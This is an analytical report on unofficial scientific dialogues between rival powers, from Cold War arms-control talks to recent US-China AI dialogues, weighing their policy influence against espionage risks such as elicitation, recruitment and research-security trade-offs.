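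Rani thinks two accounts are about equally likely. If all the technical advisers in Moscow had given up on missile defense, the leaders were surrendering little and would have signed without Pugwash. If some advisers were still hopeful, as Evangelista believes, the leaders probably would not have signed without the scientists' warnings. So there is strong evidence that American scientists changed Soviet scientists' minds, but much weaker evidence that this changed Soviet policy, even in track two's most celebrated case.

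The benefit was also smaller than the treaty's fame suggests. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defense against a full attack. But the treaty was part of the first bilateral arms control agreement between the superpowers, and later negotiators built on it.

In this case, the Americans influenced the Soviets. A suspicious general in Moscow could have accused Artsimovich of spreading an enemy's doctrine and been right about its origin.

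### Seismometers near Semipalatinsk

In 1986 American and Soviet scientists tried to use instruments to settle a technical dispute over whether a ban on underground nuclear tests could be verified. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing had left underground explosions legal because the governments could not agree on how to check a ban. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected that the visits would be a cover for spying. American opponents of a ban also claimed that the Soviets could hide tests by setting them off in huge caverns, which would muffle the shock by a factor of 300.

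Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and said a halt could not be verified. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had been considering placing seismic stations around the Nevada test site to detect small secret explosions. In *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026), he recalls realizing that no one would fund this because it would look as if he favored the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested placing stations in both countries.

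Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but a Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted on adding a call for Reagan to join the moratorium. Cochran says this effectively put an end to the letters. He then looked for a partner among Soviet scientists and found Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

Velikhov had unusually good access to Gorbachev. von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, describes a small group of Soviet experts whom Gorbachev listened to and who sought American partners because their proposals would have to work in Washington too. According to an account Cochran co-wrote, Velikhov told von Hippel in October 1985 that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put seismometers near its main test site. Cochran was by then promoting stations around both countries' test sites, and he and Velikhov seem to have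 reached the idea independently.

Velikhov and the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement in Moscow in May 1986. The first American team then spent several days in Moscow without permission to go near the test site. To get permission, Cochran signed a memorandum stating that recording nuclear weapons tests was "not necessary" to the research. The team reached Kazakhstan on July 9 with about 20 tons of equipment.

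The teams set up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site, the first about 180 kilometers away. They put the permanent instruments in boreholes 100 meters deep, away from surface noise, and chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used. A Norwegian recording from September 1979 shows why the higher frequencies help. The signal from a distant earthquake dominates the low frequencies, but a Soviet nuclear test of only half a kiloton stands out clearly at higher ones.

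The stations recorded earthquakes and background noise, and in September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions to learn how well the local rock carried high-frequency waves. A verification system would need this information, because the same explosion produces a stronger or weaker signal depending on the rock.

The US government's reaction was mixed. Before the Moscow trip, DeWind and Cochran briefed senior State Department officials, and Deputy Secretary John Whitehead replied with a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the project. DeWind's contacts in the administration sped up the permits to ship the seismometers and to use federal land in Nevada. But the Pentagon, where Richard Perle was a leading skeptic of arms control, resisted letting the Soviet scientists visit the Nevada stations, though they eventually came in 1988.

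Congress moved faster, and in August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American nuclear tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union also held back. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) say that the Soviet display of openness had a dramatic effect on the House. All three took part in these events and have a stake in their importance, but the timing makes the claim plausible. The timing also suggests that data had little to do with the vote, since the instruments had been in Kazakhstan for only about a month. Members of Congress had seen front-page reports of Americans working near a secret Soviet test site, which undercut the claim that Moscow would never accept monitoring.

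The Senate took another six years to act. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that imposed a moratorium on nuclear tests and required talks on a full ban, which produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Soviet Union's collapse surely did more to change senators' minds than the project's three seismic stations, but the project removed one technical objection and made a ban easier to defend once it was politically possible.

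The partnership also let Americans check an accusation against the Soviet Union. In 1987 Velikhov took Cochran's group and three members of the House to a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Pentagon said that the radar violated the ABM Treaty and was built to direct a missile defense battle. The visitors measured the spacing of its receivers and concluded that its wavelength was too long for that purpose and that it was an early-warning radar. But the treaty did not allow an early-warning radar at that location, so the Pentagon was right about the violation. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation two years later, and the government began to tear the radar down.

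Cochran says Velikhov was "using us" to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness. A critic in 1986 could fairly have called the seismic project overt foreign influence. Americans still learned things about Soviet testing and radar that they had wanted to know for years.

### What the AI talks can claim

On November 16, 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that China had never said this before. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the statement as the most significant result of otherwise modest official talks on AI.

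People connected with the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have suggested that their work helped. At a webinar two months later, Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense who led the American team, said the dialogue had found agreement on human control of nuclear launches and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman whose foundation supports the talks, went further and said the progress "came from" the two teams' glossary of AI terms. Both remarks are in the Brookings Institution's transcript, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

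According to the same webinar, each team wrote memos before the early meetings, including some on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were the most valuable. He explained that a military has a reason to cut corners if it believes its rival ignores such failures, and that the memos showed each side that the other understood the problem.

The two sides also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, designed so that players could not tell which country was responsible. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices often revealed what it feared most.

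Some evidence for Kahl's claim doesn't depend on hindsight. In April 2024, seven months before Lima, the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed human control of nuclear use among the points the two teams agreed on. The teams also had a way to reach officials. Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote that same month, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, that both institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments.

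But the US government did not need persuading, because, as Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out, it had already committed to human control on its own. Any influence must therefore have been on Beijing, which showed signs of interest by late 2023. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) described China as receptive on this issue while the Biden administration was pushing hard for international rules on military AI.

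Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, describes a mostly official process. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. China was wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing had to accept some distance from Moscow. Sullivan calls track two valuable but no substitute for talks between governments, and does not credit it with the statement. On the day of the statement, a reporter asked him why China had changed its position after declining to support similar language in Seoul a few months earlier. He replied that he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

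The unofficial talks probably made the idea familiar to Chinese specialists, some of whom advised their government, but whether that changed the outcome is unknown. Forrest's claim about the glossary looks the weakest, since the presidents' sentence defines no terms and is easy to understand without a glossary. Neither Kahl nor Forrest offered better evidence, such as a Chinese official who remembered using the dialogue's reports or a negotiating draft that borrowed its wording.

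Supporters also credit track two with getting AI onto the leaders' agenda. One told DefenseScoop (2024) that without such dialogues, AI probably would not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 summit, because officials on both sides needed preparation for such a complicated subject. This is plausible, and more so than a claim about the nuclear statement, since putting a subject on an agenda takes less influence than settling it. But ChatGPT had come out a year before that summit, and by then both governments had ample reason to discuss AI.

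The evidence that unofficial talks led to the 2026 agreements is even weaker. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) dates the turning point in the push for new official talks to April 7, 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown security holes in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Fear of that capability seems to have done more to restart talks between the governments than seven years of meetings. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November on humans in military decisions does resemble what the unofficial teams had agreed by 2024, but resemblance is poor evidence of influence, as it is when accusers quote an American scientist beside a Chinese official.

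Officials value the deniability of track two talks, but it also makes the talks' influence almost impossible to prove. If a convener claims credit anyway, perhaps to satisfy a funder, critics can cite the claim as an admission that a group that includes Chinese government advisers has changed American policy. R. David Edelman was more careful on the Brookings podcast in July 2026, saying only that track two would hopefully contribute better ideas than governments would otherwise have.

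### Knowledge of the rival

Talks can be useful even if they change no policy, because each side learns about the other. Former US officials made this argument at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation" because it shows where China is going with AI and what has failed there. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

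She was speaking about official talks, but unofficial ones offer similar knowledge. At the Brookings Institution webinar, Ryan Hass said that Chinese participants had been more skeptical than Americans about when, or even whether, AI would match the full range of human abilities. Dong Ting of Tsinghua explained that many Chinese companies focused on practical applications. An American official who assumes that Beijing is racing toward superintelligence would want to know this, since the assumption affects how fast the United States thinks it has to move.

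Chinese participants in these talks may say what suits their government, and anything they say can go out of date within months. By May 2026 a laboratory in Shanghai was running its own tests for extreme AI risks, and an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's. An American analyst should treat a remark at a dinner as a lead to check against published work, company behavior and other sources.

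Chu's argument is a good answer to Americans who think only China gains from talking, but it is less helpful in Beijing. A Chinese security official who reads that Americans value dialogue as a way to find and exploit weaknesses will conclude that his own scientists should stay home, or at least say less.

### "Chips for safety"

Many critics doubt that talks on AI achieve anything. Even the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, which favored modest new channels, said in September 2026 that recent talks between the United States and China had produced little but frustration. Others worry that China uses safety talks to seek a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would loosen its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures.

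The official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 gives some support to the case for talks between scientists. The United States sent technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted U.S. export controls lifted, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026). Xi complained about the same controls to Biden in Lima.

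A deal that traded chips for safety promises would be bad for the United States. The country that received the chips could keep using them even if it broke its promise to test models carefully, and such a promise is easy to abandon and hard for outsiders to check. Singer, who supports dialogue, says Washington should reject any such bargain in 2026, as it did in 2024.

His alternative is a narrow conversation about extreme risks, beginning with how to test models for them. Neither side would share its methods for extracting sensitive data from models or its specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. MacCarthy and Schonander similarly want the two governments to exchange practices in parallel, without making safety measures conditional on concessions from the other side. They cite the Lima statement as an example to follow. Each country already thought that humans should control nuclear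 weapons, so the governments negotiated only when and how to say so. They also think Washington should not use the talks to push China away from releasing its models openly, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

The events in Lima support this reply. Biden defended the export controls to Xi at the same meeting where the two leaders issued the nuclear statement, and Sullivan said afterwards that the policy would continue. In November 2026, Washington tightened access to chips three days before Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI. Both times, China wanted relief from the controls and came to an agreement without getting it. A skeptic can answer that Beijing gave up very little, since Sullivan himself said that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. That is a reason to expect modest results from talks, but it also means that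 the United States did not concede more than the agreements were worth.

Track two participants cannot grant export licenses, so they cannot offer access to chips in a negotiation. But at the webinar, Xiao Qian said that more sanctions made the dialogue harder to hold. Americans who have spent years building such a channel may therefore start to oppose new controls to protect it, even if nobody in Beijing asks them to. A convener can reduce this risk by keeping chips off the agenda and out of joint statements. American participants can also say publicly that the talks should continue whatever Washington decides about exports. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, has argued similarly about official talks, saying that even an escalation need not rule out cooperation on AI safety.

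## How intelligence services use scientific meetings

An intelligence service can benefit from a scientific dialogue even if every participant is honest. The convener brings together people with valuable knowledge, tells them who the others are, and gives them a polite reason to question one another. Annual meetings give acquaintances time to become friends. Non-attribution rules make it awkward to complain publicly that one guest kept asking about a particular laboratory. Counterintelligence officers, who try to detect and block foreign spying and covert influence, would worry about such a meeting before they had evidence against any participant.

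In *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, testimony to a US congressional commission, the Australian researcher Joske (2023) describes how Chinese intelligence works inside the "united front" system, the agencies that manage the Communist Party's relations with outsiders, including scientists. As early as 1939, Zhou Enlai, who later became premier, called for "nestling intelligence in the united front". According to Joske, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, and the military both run organizations that look like ordinary outreach bodies but employ undercover officers. In one American example, united front officials gave an association of Chinese PhDs a list of potential members, and the association then helped recruit US-based scientists into Chinese government talent programs.

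If Joske is right, an American cannot judge a Chinese institute by the quality of its public work, because the seminars may be real and the scholars sincere even if one of their colleagues reports to the ministry.

### From a seminar to a paid report

Elicitation means drawing protected information out of someone through conversation that seems ordinary. A guest might make a slightly wrong remark about how an AI company tests its models and wait for an expert to correct him. AI research is vulnerable to this because some of its most valuable secrets are short. A model's weights are far too long to pass on in conversation, but an expert can reveal in one sentence that an expensive training method failed, which could save a competitor months of work.

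Recruitment also starts with conversation. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, was a doctoral student in public policy when he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015 on Southeast Asian politics. Afterwards, several people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them worked for Chinese intelligence. Yeo and the prosecutors agreed on these facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, which accompanied his guilty plea in 2020.

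Yeo's handlers wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt". At a meeting in a hotel room, one of them asked for material on the US Commerce Department, artificial intelligence and the trade war. In about 2018, Yeo invented a consulting company and advertised jobs, as instructed. He received more than 400 résumés and said 90% came from American military and government personnel with security clearances. He also searched a professional networking site, whose algorithm kept suggesting new targets. His handlers advised him to find out whether a person was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children.

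At least three Americans helped Yeo. A civilian on the F-35B fighter program told him what Japan's purchase of the aircraft would mean for the region. An Army officer at the Pentagon was paid at least $2,000 to write about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. A State Department employee wrote about a serving member of the cabinet. Yeo told his writers that the reports were for clients in Asia. He spent the first half of 2019 in Washington, where he went to think-tank events to look for more writers. That November he flew back to ask the Army officer for classified information, but law enforcement stopped him at the airport and later arrested him.

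Prosecutors did not allege in the statement that any of the three had given Yeo classified documents. He learned from the small commissions who would write for money, and he planned to ask for secrets later. A researcher who accepts a fee for a harmless background paper may be at the same early stage of recruitment without knowing it.

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer who spoke fluent Mandarin, got much further. He lost his clearance when he left government in 2012. Axios' *Ex-CIA officer found guilty of espionage* (2018) recounts that a Chinese headhunter contacted him in early 2017 and passed him to a supposed think-tank employee. The contact, who used the name Michael Yang, said he worked for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The academy is real, so an American who looked it up would have found real scholars there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI had judged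 that Chinese intelligence officers had been using it as cover since at least 2014.

Mallory met Yang in Shanghai that March and April and said he quickly realized whom Yang worked for. Yang gave him a phone for secret communication. FBI analysts later found that Mallory had prepared at least five classified documents for sending and that at least two had gone through. One of the five contained details that could identify people who had helped the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that he was paid $25,000 and wrote to Yang, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid". His lawyers argued that he had meant to lure Chinese handlers into a trap for the CIA. A jury convicted him in 2018. The judge later acquitted him on two counts because they had been tried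 in the wrong district, and in May 2019 sentenced him to 20 years in prison on the rest.

Many people who attend AI dialogues resemble these two targets, though neither man was attending one. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks rely on former officials, who may have held clearances for decades and who regard an email from a Chinese think tank as routine. In both cases the serious damage came from private contact afterwards, which a convener would not normally see. A convener can at least ask participants to report any later offer of consulting work, a paid paper or a free trip, and explain why a small fee matters.

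### Devices and emails

Participants travel with phones and laptops, and someone who has a laptop for a few minutes at a border or in a hotel room can copy its contents or install software that keeps sending out data after the owner goes home. Yeo's handlers took this danger seriously when he went to the United States. One told him to leave his phone and notebooks behind, and they ordered him not to contact them from there because the US government might intercept the messages. This evidence is indirect, since neither Yeo's case nor Mallory's involved tampering with a visitor's device.

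An attacker can also reach participants at home. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that SweetSpecter, a Chinese hacking group, has tried since at least 2024 to break into OpenAI with deceptive emails written for particular recipients. A dialogue makes such emails easier to write because participants expect attachments from people they have met only once. Participants can reduce both risks by traveling with a blank laptop that holds only the papers for the meeting and by exchanging documents through one agreed channel.

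### The China Reform Forum

An intelligence service may also use a meeting to shape what the other side believes. In November 2003 Zheng Bijian, a senior Communist Party figure, gave a widely read speech on China's "peaceful rise", the idea that China could grow powerful without challenging the American-led order. Henry Kissinger praised it as a "quasi-official policy statement". Zheng promoted the idea through the China Reform Forum, a think tank that prominent Americans valued as a guide to the Chinese government's thinking.

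In his 2022 book *Spies and Lies*, Joske argues that the forum was "simply an MSS-controlled front group", as quoted in The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China's Peaceful Rise*. If so, Americans who thought they were learning what Chinese leaders wanted were hearing what an intelligence service wanted them to believe. The ministry could do this without stealing anything, just by controlling which Chinese experts the visitors met and what subjects came up.

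Joske tells a similar story about the financier George Soros, who set up a fund in the 1980s to support Chinese civil society. The fund had to work with a local partner, which Joske identifies as a front led by a senior MSS agent.

The legal scholar Ku (2023), in *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, finds this evidence of penetration convincing but doubts that the penetration changed American policy much. In the early 2000s China was not yet pressing its claims in the South China Sea or regularly entering waters around the islands it disputes with Japan. The United States was occupied with terrorism and wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so its leaders wanted a quiet relationship with China. Ku thinks they would probably have reached the same view without help from the MSS. Joske's account is therefore much stronger evidence of *direction* by a foreign state than of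 *effect* on American policy.

Ku wants Americans to apply an "MSS discount" to most of what their Chinese counterparts tell them and to check claims about Beijing's intentions against other evidence, but he does not conclude that they should stay away. The discount would apply to the doubts Chinese participants voiced about human-level AI in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Those doubts may well be sincere, but an intelligence service that hoped to make Washington less anxious about Chinese AI would spread the same message.

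### CSIS and CICIR

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large think tank in Beijing, poses a different problem because Americans know about its connection to Chinese intelligence. The Open Source Center, a US government unit that studied foreign media, set out the evidence in *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). In 2009, a magazine published by China's official news agency described CICIR as "subordinate" to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Geng Huichang, CICIR's president in the early 1990s, later became minister of state security. The political scientist David Shambaugh wrote that the ministry provided most of CICIR's funding. But the center found no other senior MSS official who had worked at CICIR, and some of the more colorful claims came from Hong Kong magazines that the center considered sensationalist.

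CICIR has nevertheless held a long series of cybersecurity talks with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS is aware of the institute's ties to the MSS. *China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR)*, from CSIS's own translation project, places the institute under the ministry and credits it with significant influence on how China's leaders think about foreign policy.

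*Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, published by the research organization RAND, traces the US-China cyber talks to a Chinese proposal in 2009, when American complaints about Chinese hacking were growing. The two sides held nine sessions between December 2009 and February 2015. So many officials joined over time that RAND considered the talks closer to track 1.5 than to track two. Some of the Americans came from US intelligence agencies, according to a 2012 *Guardian* report reprinted in the *Mail & Guardian*. A Chinese security officer could therefore have made the same complaint about the American delegation.

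A counterpart like CICIR is riskier than a university because participants should assume that whatever they say will reach an intelligence service. The service's analysts can compare a remark from a meeting with stolen documents or with what another American said a year earlier. They can also notice who is indiscreet, needs money or has quarreled with an employer. And an accuser at home can truthfully say that CSIS spent years in private talks with an arm of China's spy ministry.

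CICIR's connection to the MSS also makes it useful. Americans who want to warn China's leaders about a danger need a contact those leaders listen to, and the MSS has better access to them than most professors do. In the talks on hacking, the Americans also hoped to change the behavior of Chinese institutions, including the security agencies. *Three Observations on China's Approach to State Action in Cyberspace* (Sulmeyer and Chang 2017) reports that the Chinese side at the tenth round, in Beijing in January 2017, included people from the foreign and defense ministries, the internet regulator, the national computer emergency team and, through think-tank links, the security services. Few of them would have been there if the dialogue had admitted only independent scholars.

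The Americans learned a good deal. RAND describes Chinese participants worried about their country's dependence on American technology. One said that 17 provinces had at some point lost the service that directs internet traffic to the right addresses. In 2017 the Chinese side insisted that nobody could reliably trace a cyberattack to its source, or that only the United States could. Sulmeyer and Chang were surprised at how widely their counterparts shared this view. The view matters in a crisis because a government that does not believe attacks can be traced will probably dismiss an accusation as a pretext. Adam Segal, another participant, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017) that the two sides also worked through scenarios, explaining how they might respond to an attack and what help they would expect from other states.

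The talks did much less to change anyone's position. RAND found both sides saying largely the same things in 2015 as six years earlier. The Chinese would not discuss whether stealing commercial secrets was legitimate, although this was the main American complaint. Lemos (2012) reported in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* that the participants had discussed limits on cyberattacks and better communication in a crisis but had reached no agreement on espionage. If Beijing proposed the talks to deflect complaints about spying, it partly succeeded.

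Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached a cybersecurity agreement in 2015, but the talks deserve limited credit for it. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* describes an American strategy that combined pressure with accommodation. In December 2013, US officials gave China a paper that raised the possibility of sanctions and indictments. The Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for hacking.

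The dialogue between CSIS and CICIR lasted longer than the first official channel. It paused in 2013, when the governments' working group on cyber issues began. China walked out of that group after the 2014 indictments, and the CSIS-CICIR talks resumed in February 2015. *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* (Segal, 2017) reports that they continued through the change of administration in Washington, with another session in November 2017.

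Two features of the talks probably helped CSIS defend them. Anyone could find out whom CSIS was dealing with, so journalists had no hidden connection to expose. The Americans also did not flatter their hosts. James Lewis, the CSIS expert who has led the talks, told the *Guardian* in 2012 that the Chinese military was "very hostile" and saw the United States as a target, so an accuser would have trouble presenting him as Beijing's mouthpiece.

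AI conveners will also have to decide how to deal with CICIR. Concordia AI's newsletter noted that CICIR published an essay on US-China coexistence just before the May 2026 summit. An openly declared connection to the MSS is easier to manage than a hidden one, such as the one Joske alleges at the China Reform Forum. American participants can prepare with their own government, say nothing they would mind the MSS knowing, and treat what they hear as a message the ministry is content for them to receive.

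### How much open science gives away

American officials had the same argument about the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Moscow was making a concerted effort to acquire Western military technology, and some officials wanted to restrict what university scientists published or told foreigners. The Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson of Cornell University. It reported in September 1982 that open communication among scientists, compared with other channels, posed no "material danger from near-term military implications". The panel thought most university research should stay completely open, some should be classified, and a small "gray area" in between should have limited restrictions.

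These findings appear in *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), the second of two studies in which JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, asked whether China had changed the answer. The first, *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), drew on classified as well as public evidence. It found real problems, including undisclosed commitments to Chinese institutions and collaborations in which China gave little back, but called their scale and scope "poorly defined". Some JASON members had seen foreign scholars in their own research groups pass on sensitive information, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. JASON also found that security officials had sometimes mistaken ordinary academic sharing for theft, the American Institute of Physics reported.

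In 2019 JASON advised against closing off whole fields, and five years later it still thought the case for open research was sound. But it had become more doubtful about working with China, whose government was steering basic research toward military needs and restricting the flow of information out of the country. JASON warned that this could severely limit what Americans gained from collaboration. It recommended assessing risk project by project, because projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks.

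Corson's conclusion applies less well to AI. The panel could reassure officials partly because basic science usually took a long time to be used in weapons. JASON noted in 2024 that academic research and its applications had moved closer together, and that technologies such as large language models now often pass from civilian companies to the military. A conversation about an unpublished training method could have military value within a year. Corson's conclusion still applies to published work and general principles of safety, which most participants in an AI dialogue say they want to discuss.

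### How AI companies lose secrets

Recent evidence points mainly to routes other than scientific meetings. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than two thousand pages about Google's AI technology, including how its data centers work. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to President Trump's agenda, discussed the case before a House committee that April. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), names dishonest insiders and hacking as the most serious threats to AI companies' secrets.

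A developer can distill a rival's model without a spy or a break-in, by sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Mahmood argues that distillation explains why the best Chinese models had stayed so consistently about seven months behind American ones. It may be part of the explanation, but Chinese developers also read the same published research and do a lot of their own. Mahmood concedes that the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

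Hardware is also smuggled out. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, called for much tougher action against chip smuggling and criticized the Trump administration for easing export limits. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the hearing that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. Another witness said the MSS would now be looking at frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

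None of these losses required a scientific meeting. A Chinese company that wants Anthropic's capabilities can learn far more from 13 million answers than from a weekend with an Anthropic researcher, and Ding already had access to Google's files through his job. Canceling every track-two dialogue would leave all these routes open.

The public record probably understates how much people reveal in conversation. A company can count fraudulent accounts and search an engineer's downloads, but it usually has no record of what its staff say to outsiders. Mahmood quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who complained that AI researchers talk freely at parties in San Francisco and that a Chinese laboratory could hire someone with "all the secrets in their head". If he is right, a dialogue adds little to the large amount that already leaks, although it could still help a foreign service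 identify the right person to approach. The risk depends mostly on who attends. A professor who works from published papers has few secrets to reveal, while an engineer who helped train an unreleased model could do serious harm by saying too much in answer to a question.

### The cost of suspecting the wrong people

Many officials and commentators focus on nationality rather than access. Mahmood estimates that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and that most of these are probably Chinese citizens. A Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, which he says leaves them "little choice but to comply".

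People do face this pressure, especially if they have family in China. But for an employer, the law is evidence only of what Beijing could demand from a researcher, not of whether a particular researcher has been asked or has agreed. Nationality would also have been a poor guide to who was spying in the two spy cases. Mallory was an American with a long government career, and Yeo was a Singaporean who looked for Americans with clearances. Their handlers were interested in access, debts and grievances.

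Because spies are rare, screening a whole field for them is likely to flag far more innocent scientists than guilty ones. Suppose that two of every thousand scientists pass on secrets, and that a screening method catches both but wrongly flags one innocent person in twenty. It will produce about fifty innocent suspects for the two guilty ones. The real numbers are unknown, but JASON found that investigators had confused collaboration with theft, which suggests that such mistakes happen. A scientist who has shared a draft with a colleague in Shanghai may find it very hard to prove that she did not intend to pass on secrets.

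The United States would also lose people it needs. According to JASON's 2019 study, the number of American full-time graduate students in computer science rose by 45% between 1995 and 2015, to 12,539, while the number of international students rose almost sixfold, to 45,970. In 2024 JASON warned that formal controls on research can raise its cost and discourage some people from working in the United States. Federal agencies must apply their research security rules without discriminating by race, ethnicity or national origin, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that five major funders of science had adopted safeguards against this to varying degrees.

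Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States are often the participants who can follow both languages, explain why a proposal sounds insulting in Beijing, and notice when a Chinese colleague is reciting an official line. They also have the most to fear from an investigation, so they may be among the first to stop coming. If they do, the remaining Americans become easier to mislead, which is itself a counterintelligence problem.

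JASON's main recommendation in 2019 was that researchers should disclose their foreign commitments and possible conflicts of interest, and that universities and funders should treat a failure to do so as seriously as other scientific misconduct. A convener can apply the same rule to participants of every nationality, asking each about paid foreign work, current access to secrets and any approach from a foreign official. Someone like Mallory would lie on the form, but honest participants would have a dated record to show if someone later accused them of hiding something.

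## What may be discussed: limits on technical content

A convener who worries about spying can limit a dialogue's subjects as well as its guest list. If scientists from rival states keep to harmless subjects, an intelligence service should gain little from listening, and an accuser should find little to attack. The experience of American and Chinese nuclear scientists in the 1990s only partly supports this. A program between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories kept to subjects such as guarding storerooms, and it ended in 1999 amid accusations of espionage. Other scientists discussed nuclear testing and weapons in space through a committee of the US National Academies, and that channel still exists.

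### Guarding nuclear material together

American weapons scientists first visited their Chinese counterparts in the 1980s, when both governments saw the Soviet Union as the main threat. Those contacts ended after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. In February 1994, six senior officials from China's nuclear complex toured Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories.

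That July, the State Department asked for regular exchanges, limited at first to arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* by Prindle (1998), who managed the China projects at Sandia. *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, credits Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, with leading the effort. The China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons, agreed to take part in 1995.

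Washington wanted this because China had missed decades of arms control negotiations, which left its weapons scientists knowing little about how countries check each other's compliance. The United States also wanted China to join a ban on nuclear tests, and worried that Chinese organizations were supplying Pakistan's nuclear program.

The program was small. At its peak, the American budget paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory, and neither country sent the other money. A group of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the White House and other agencies approved every topic. The first four were protecting and accounting for nuclear material, atmospheric modeling, monitoring technology, and ways to monitor a test ban. The group later added export controls.

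In the largest project, the scientists demonstrated how to protect and account for nuclear material. The demonstration opened on July 21, 1998, at a civilian research institute about 45 kilometers from Beijing, in a vault-like room with real nuclear material inside. The Chinese provided instruments that measure such material without damaging it, and the Americans provided sensors, accounting software, and a computer that displayed alarms and showed who had entered. A country with this equipment can measure its plutonium or uranium and notice if any is taken, but it learns nothing about building a better bomb.

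At a workshop on export controls in Beijing in August 1997, American scientists explained how they help their government decide which nuclear technologies to restrict. Eighteen CAEP scientists traveled 28 hours to attend. One CAEP representative said that his institute should play the same role in China, because "the government has to listen to us." The American embassy valued the workshop as its only access to the military side of China's nuclear industry.

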